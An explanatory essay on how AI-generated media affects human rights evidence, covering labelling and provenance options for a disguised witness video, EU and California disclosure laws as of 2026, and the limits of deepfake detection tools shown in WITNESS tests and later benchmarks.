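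Under a general labelling rule, the video is marked "AI-generated". Viewers learn from the label not to trust the face, but not that the words are the woman's own. She stays safe, but fewer people believe her, and the militia's supporters can treat the label as an admission that the group invented everything.

In a detailed record, the group could explain that it filmed a real interview, replaced the woman's face and voice to protect her, and did not change her words. Viewers need to know this, but they still have to trust the group because they cannot compare the video with the original. An exact time and place might also identify the woman in a small town, and a C2PA record can include a thumbnail of an earlier version of the file, which here would show her real face. The group would have to remove these details before publishing.

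An identity requirement would add the name of whoever made the video or used the AI tool. Viewers would know whom to hold responsible, but the militia could find the interviewer and, through the interviewer, the witness. The witness would probably refuse to speak, leaving viewers with no testimony to assess.

The detailed record is clearly the best of the three if the group can decide what goes into it. This supports Gregory and Vazquez Llorente's insistence on redaction as well as anonymity. They also warned that redaction gets harder when a file mixes real and synthetic material, as this one does.

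### Should governments require any of this?

The best reason for a broad mandate is that platforms can find most AI images automatically if every generator marks its output. When only some companies take part, a missing mark is little evidence that an image is real. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI disclosure, describes the harms lawmakers had in mind. Websites that make fake nude images received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, and a company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

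Neither example makes a good case for labels. A fake nude image of a schoolgirl harms her even if it is labeled, and a thief who uses a deepfake on a video call will not label it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, opposed labelling mandates in 2024. The argument against any mandate is that honest people will comply, while dishonest people will remove the mark or use a generator that never adds it. The public may then trust unmarked content. Governments can instead punish fraud or sexual abuse directly, whatever software the offender used.

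This is a strong objection to relying on visible labels to stop liars. It is weaker against hidden marks that the generator adds, because many people who make or forward AI images have no reason to remove the marks, and a mark that survives is useful evidence. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente are between the two camps, since they could accept required marks for AI output but not for ordinary footage.

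### The European Union's rules

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Omnibus did not change the substance of the transparency duties. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it did give generators already on the market extra time to comply with the marking requirement, but that extension ended on 2 December 2026.

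Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect it. Organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes with a disclosure that people can see or hear, and cannot rely on the hidden mark alone. Breaking any of these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

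In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, providers are generally expected to use several layers of marking, so that one can survive if another fails. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. An icon could help address a complaint in the 2023 article that lawmakers had neglected the language of labels, but it cannot show which part of a video is synthetic.

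The EU firmly agrees with Gregory and Vazquez Llorente on identity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. WITNESS had asked for the same focus in *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* (2025). The statement does not name Vazquez Llorente, and the Commission bases its rule on data protection law, so the match is not evidence that she or Gregory influenced the rule.

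WITNESS also wanted the "recipe" of AI use to stay with a file through editing and reuse. The guidelines fall short of this because they don't require providers to keep a full history. A mark showing only that AI manipulated the file can satisfy them. For the hypothetical witness, such a mark is closer to the general label than to the detailed record.

The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They define deepfakes broadly, to include realistic objects, places and events as well as people, even people who do not exist but plausibly could. The witness's synthetic face would probably count, so a human rights group publishing her testimony in the EU should expect to label it.

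Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it. The company behind the generator must still mark the file, but the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve that mark. A private person could therefore post a deepfake of a massacre without a visible label, while a human rights group would have to label a real witness's protected testimony. This is an awkward result for a rule meant to reduce deception, though other laws may still apply to the deepfake.

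### Satire and minor edits

The EU still requires disclosure for satirical deepfakes, but if the satire is evident to the audience, the creator can place the disclosure where it does not spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the standard label applies. These rules are more permissive than the blanket restrictions Gregory and Vazquez Llorente feared, but they give little help to satire that works by looking like news. Documentary makers also face a case-by-case judgement, and one who disguises a witness with a synthetic face would be unwise to count on the lighter rule.

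The line for minor edits is harder to draw. The guidelines require a mark for replacing a face but not for blurring it, which makes sense because a blur is easier to notice than a realistic new face. But the exempt edits also include removing or obscuring a background, which an investigator may need to work out where an atrocity video was filmed. A provider could reasonably treat that edit as routine for a video call, but it could matter a great deal in a war crimes case. The exemption does not cover edits that substantially change the meaning, so the same tool may need to mark one video and not another.

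The draft guidelines of May 2026 required marking for AI translation and for the colouring of black-and-white images, according to the law firm Covington. The final version, two months later, exempts both. A colourised photograph of an old massacre can now circulate without a mark, even though the software may have guessed the colour of the uniforms.

With these exceptions, companies can apply the rule to clear cases, such as noise reduction or a face swap, but the exceptions do not give a generator a reliable way to detect when removing a passer-by changes what a photograph means. Recording the edit itself would avoid some of that guesswork, which is a good argument for the detailed records that the EU decided not to require.

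### California's rules

The California AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature delayed it from January. It originally required large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI images, video and audio and to offer users a visible label. On 30 September, the latest amendment, SB 1000, became law with immediate effect. It removed the requirement to offer a visible label and extended the Act to smaller providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

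The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, had warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled media is authentic and labelled media is suspect, whether or not either is true, which is almost exactly the problem of implied truth and falsehood. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the state's wider plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real". Hidden marks would still lead to this problem if platforms later used them to label content "fake" or "real".

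California's disclosure is more detailed than the one the EU requires. SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) calls for the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The label "altered" would help the hypothetical witness because it at least suggests that there was an original. Providers must also offer a free verification tool, which must not reveal personal information found in the file unless the person concerned consents.

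The unique identifier could still expose the group that edited a published video, if the provider's logs link the identifier to an account and a court orders the provider to disclose them. The Act limits what providers may do with data from the verification tool, but a group working under a hostile government would be wise to find out what the generator itself stores.

California exempts a short list of minor edits, including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to colour. The list is easier to apply than the EU's test of whether an edit changes meaning, but it is cruder. Cropping is exempt even when it removes a gunman from a photograph and so changes the story. Blurring a face is not on the list, so a generative tool that blurs a witness's face would have to leave a disclosure in California but not in the EU.

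The state's rules also cover more of the supply chain. Providers that discover a licensee has disabled the disclosure have 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. Sites that host generators for download face restrictions on distributing non-compliant ones. From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data, show it to users and let them view or download it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). These rules come much closer than Article 50 to solving the problem of stripped records.

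### Can provenance stay optional?

Neither law makes people attach provenance to ordinary footage. California comes closer, because its rules will cover cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from January 2028. Manufacturers must give users the option of a hidden disclosure, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the disclosure as on by default, whereas Gregory and Vazquez Llorente asked for opt-in. A frightened person who is filming would therefore have to know about the disclosure to switch it off.

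Leaving provenance data off a video may also count against the filmer. Once platforms show the camera and date beside one video and nothing beside another, some viewers will wonder what the second filmer had to hide. In court, a defence lawyer could ask why someone disabled a feature that was on by default. Fear of reprisals is a good reason, but an anonymous filmer will not be in court to explain it.

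Vazquez Llorente's support for controlled capture at the ICC adds to this pressure, as does the proposal by WITNESS and TRUE on what should accompany a video. Both give an advantage to people who can supply a complete record. Provenance can probably stay optional in law, but people will be less free to leave it out as more institutions expect it.

WITNESS told the European Commission that nobody should dismiss authentic material just because it lacks a label or provenance. Article 50 cannot guarantee that, because its duties concern AI systems and their output, not how people judge other material. Judges could adopt the principle in their guidance on evidence. Platforms could help by showing provenance records where they exist, without adding warnings to material that lacks them.

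## Deepfake detection and who can use it

When a video has no provenance record, detection tools can still estimate from its pixels or sound whether AI generated or altered it. Vazquez Llorente argues, both in her own work and with colleagues at WITNESS, that these tools are useful but work worst for many of the people who most need them.

### How a detector works

Developers start with a large collection of files they know to be real or AI-made. They run the files through a model, compare its output with the right answers, and adjust the model to reduce its errors. After many rounds, the output depends on statistical patterns that separate the two groups, such as faint regularities in texture left by a generator.

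The developers don't choose these patterns, so the model may rely on the wrong ones. If the fakes in the collection were all sharp portraits and the real pictures were all compressed phone photos, a model could score well just by measuring compression. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that many detectors learn quirks of their dataset instead of general signs of manipulation.

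The detector gives each new file a score, which the tool shows as a percentage or converts into a yes or no. A result of "85% human" means that the file resembles the real examples in the training data more than the fake ones. It does not mean that 85% of the picture is real, or that 85 of every 100 such pictures are. Users who don't know what those examples were, or when the developers last updated them, can't tell how much to rely on the score.

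A detector's failure to find signs of AI does not prove that a file is authentic. A fake may come from a generator newer than the detector's training data, or from ordinary editing software that the detector was not designed to catch. The footage may also be genuine but from a different war. WITNESS once received two audio files and a video from social media channels linked to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The experts it consulted found no signs of AI, but Vazquez Llorente noted that the models are less accurate outside English and that the result did not rule out traditional editing.

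### The February 2024 test

In February 2024, shirin anlen, a technologist at WITNESS, and Vazquez Llorente tried out free or low-cost public online detectors. They named eight: Optic, Hive Moderation, V7, Invid, Deepware Scanner, Illuminarty, DeepID and an open-source image detector. Their account is in the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*.

One tool rated a downloaded robocall that imitated President Biden's voice 74% likely to be fake, but rated a re-recording of the same call "highly likely real". When given screenshots of AI avatars from videos supporting a military coup in West Africa, the tools misclassified more than half as not AI-generated. Re-recordings and screenshots lose some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Social media platforms cause similar losses when they compress uploads, even if nobody intends to deceive.

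Other failures happened when images differed from the tools' training data. A plugin built to detect faces from an older kind of generator rated a portrait from Midjourney, which uses a different technique, as likely to be a real person. Another tool, trained on wholly AI-generated images, rated a screenshot from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as likely to be real.

Detection tools also performed poorly on partial edits. The pair used AI to replace a car with a tank in a real photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and to add smoke and extend the buildings in a photograph from the Gaza war. Tools rated both results as probably not AI-generated. Much of each picture still came from a real camera, so a score for the whole image can easily miss the edited part.

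These are selected examples, and the pair did not report running the same set of real and fake files through every tool, so their test gives no error rates or fair ranking. They called their findings preliminary. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) later said that they had "directly compared the reliability" of the tools, which is more than the test can support. The test does show that tools journalists were using at the time failed in these ways.

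### Who the tools work for

Detectors work best on a clear, original recording of one well-known person talking to the camera, and footage of abuses is rarely like that. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe a Sudanese recording in a language the tools could not process, and a video of a Ghanaian politician in which darker skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis. In a Venezuelan case, there were too few public recordings of a local journalist for experts to make a comparison.

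Deepfake detectors trained on recordings of one person can be much more accurate than general ones. Vazquez Llorente cites 99% accuracy for a model built around President Zelenskyy, whereas general audio detectors do about as well as human listeners. This training requires recordings of the person, which may not be available for a village activist as they are for a president with hours of speeches online.

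Participants at the WITNESS workshop in Nairobi still worried more about "shallowfakes", media edited without AI, than about deepfakes. They saw detection as one part of a response, useful both for exposing forgeries and for defending real footage. Jackson and Castellanos (2023), in *Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Generative AI and Synthetic Media*, report that participants also considered a free tool inaccessible to anyone who lacked the skills to use it. One fact-checker consulted for *TRIED* similarly complained about a voice tool that required programming in Python.

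In August 2023, WITNESS brought together more than 25 people from South America and Mexico in Bogotá. WITNESS (2023) reported that participants wanted stronger regional networks to make up for a lack of money and institutional support, and concluded that long-term solutions should include access to detection tools. The workshops are good evidence of what people on the front line want, but neither they nor the individual cases measure how much worse the tools perform in, say, Khmer than in English.

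### How the Rapid Response Force handles a case

WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to provide the missing expertise. Vazquez Llorente, Castellanos and Agunwa (2023) described it as a pilot through which members of the International Fact-Checking Network could submit suspected deepfakes. The pilot drew on about 40 research and commercial experts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

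A case starts when a journalist, fact-checker or human rights group sends WITNESS a file, either because it looks fake or because someone has dismissed it as fake. WITNESS passes it to forensic specialists, who run their own tools and interpret the results. Some decline a file if its quality is too poor. If the tools disagree, the specialists may trace related accounts or compare the file with similar images. WITNESS then explains their findings in plain language, including what might have made the results unreliable, so the journalist can weigh them with other evidence.

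Checking a suspected deepfake can take elaborate work that few newsrooms could do themselves. In one case, people claimed that a recording showed the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the media. A team generated its own AI version of Claure's voice and compared it with the recording (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*).

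Even this help does not always produce an answer. Sam Gregory described three of the Force's audio cases in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). One recording, of a politician calling a voter gullible, proved real. A second, which a politician had dismissed as AI, was also real. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, and the experts could not determine whether it was genuine.

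### Later evaluations

WITNESS has since developed TRIED, a checklist for judging detection tools. Its six criteria cover performance on real-world material, clear explanations, accessibility, fairness, regular updates and fit with other verification methods. It is a good list of questions for a newsroom to ask a vendor, but it does not produce error rates.

*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a second benchmark, made with Microsoft and Northwestern University. It contains more than 50,000 items from a wide range of generators, plus cases from the Rapid Response Force. Experts labelled those cases likely manipulated, likely authentic or, when they could not reach a conclusion, inconsistent. The 40,000 synthetic audio clips use scripts from a collection of English speech, so they cannot be used to measure the language gap WITNESS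 complains about.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for error rates. It reports tests of detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects political media that spread on social platforms, mostly in the United States. About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have been right about that often. Only four of the nine commercial image tools were more accurate than such a program, and none of the three commercial video tools were.

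The share of fakes that a tool passed as real is more informative. For images, it was under 6% for Reality Defender, 18.5% for Hive Moderation and 57% for Illuminarty. Hive and Illuminarty were among the eight tools named in 2024. Hive missed 66% of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues interpret that figure as a tendency to call real videos fake, but by their own numbers Hive correctly cleared about 29 of the 32 real videos, which implies that it tended to pass fakes as real.

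The test also measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. Guessing gives 50%. The best academic detectors reached about 75% for images and 74% for videos, while GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot model, reached 97% and 85%. GPT-5's results may not carry over to new footage from a conflict, because fact-checkers or news media had already examined every item in the test and some chatbots can look up such reports online.

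Thompson, in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, describes a 2026 New York Times test that ran over 1,000 scans using more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones. This helps people defending genuine footage, but it also makes a verdict of "real" weak evidence, because a tool that rarely flags anything as fake will get most real images right.

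*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to atrocity footage. The researchers paired 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events with 16,056 AI-generated ones. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 68–99% on earlier tests but averaged only 44–57% on this one, depending on which AI generator made the fakes. Models trained to spot AI video recognised 46% of the fakes in a smaller set, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated sharing the clips on social media. These were mostly research systems, so the best commercial tools may do better.

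### What still holds from 2024

The warning about degraded copies has held up well. The simulation supports it, and in 2025 the Rapid Response Force struggled with footage of Israeli strikes in Tehran that someone had filmed from a monitor. The results of Liang and colleagues show that the point about mismatched training data holds too. Vazquez Llorente also warned that detectors built around faces would do badly on buildings and weapons, and Wojciak and anlen report this problem with footage of explosions.

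Partial edits are still hard to detect. Most detectors in the New York Times test missed AI alterations to real pictures, including one the White House had posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

Other parts of the 2024 account are out of date. Some paid tools now do well on fully generated images, and Thompson found that Sensity and Resemble.ai identified fake audio even when it was heavily altered. Wojciak and anlen still call audio the hardest type to check, probably because the Force receives noisy phone calls in languages that are scarce in training data. According to the 2024 article, no company offered the public a way to check whether its generator had made an image, but laws in the EU and California now require one.

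### Objections to wider access

If anyone can use a good detector, forgers can use it too, and learn which fakes will pass. Some participants in Nairobi favoured open-source tools, but most accepted that unrestricted release would soon make a detector obsolete. They preferred to give access to trusted people close to affected communities, and Vazquez Llorente and her co-authors took the same position. But somebody then has to decide who counts as trusted, and a small group without international contacts may not get access.

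This compromise is reasonable for the most advanced tools, but restricting tools that companies already sell to any customer would achieve little. Anlen and Wojciak also propose that developers publish what a tool is designed to detect and where it fails, while keeping the source code and exact training data private. That would help honest users more than forgers.

Detectors need training data with more faces, accents and languages from the places where they now fail, but a government could use a database of activists' voices to find those activists. Vazquez Llorente supported using more biometric data, yet warned that mass surveillance often precedes mass atrocities. These positions are easiest to reconcile for public figures, whose recordings are already widely available. For a frightened witness, the gain in accuracy is unlikely to justify the danger, and investigators should rely on other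 evidence. Investigators also need to know what an online tool does with the files they upload.

The most serious objection is that a wrong result can discredit real footage and give liars something to cite. Online detectors wrongly labelled the Myanmar confession a fake. In Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video used in legal proceedings against protesters, and experts had to explain that the tool was reacting to blurred areas and a red circle someone had added to highlight a detail.

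Vazquez Llorente proposed that the ICC have software sort material and people make the decisions, which limits this danger. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, and a tool that catches 80% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of real videos. It will flag 40 fakes and 95 real videos. Checking those 135 first would quickly find most of the fakes, but discarding them would throw away 95 genuine recordings. Ten fakes would also remain among the other 865, so any video intended for court still needs a proper check.

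Human analysis requires more than watching the video carefully. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues called real clips AI-generated in 23% of their judgments. Columbia Journalism Review describes an experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on a detector, especially when its result matched their first instinct. Analysts' conclusions are more reliable when they can find the original file, match the location or speak to a witness.

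Leaked phone calls often can't be checked by matching buildings or running a reverse image search. Investigators may then have to rely mainly on a detector, even though the recording is often poor and in a language the detector handles badly. If voice comparison doesn't help either, they should say that nobody can tell whether the call is real.
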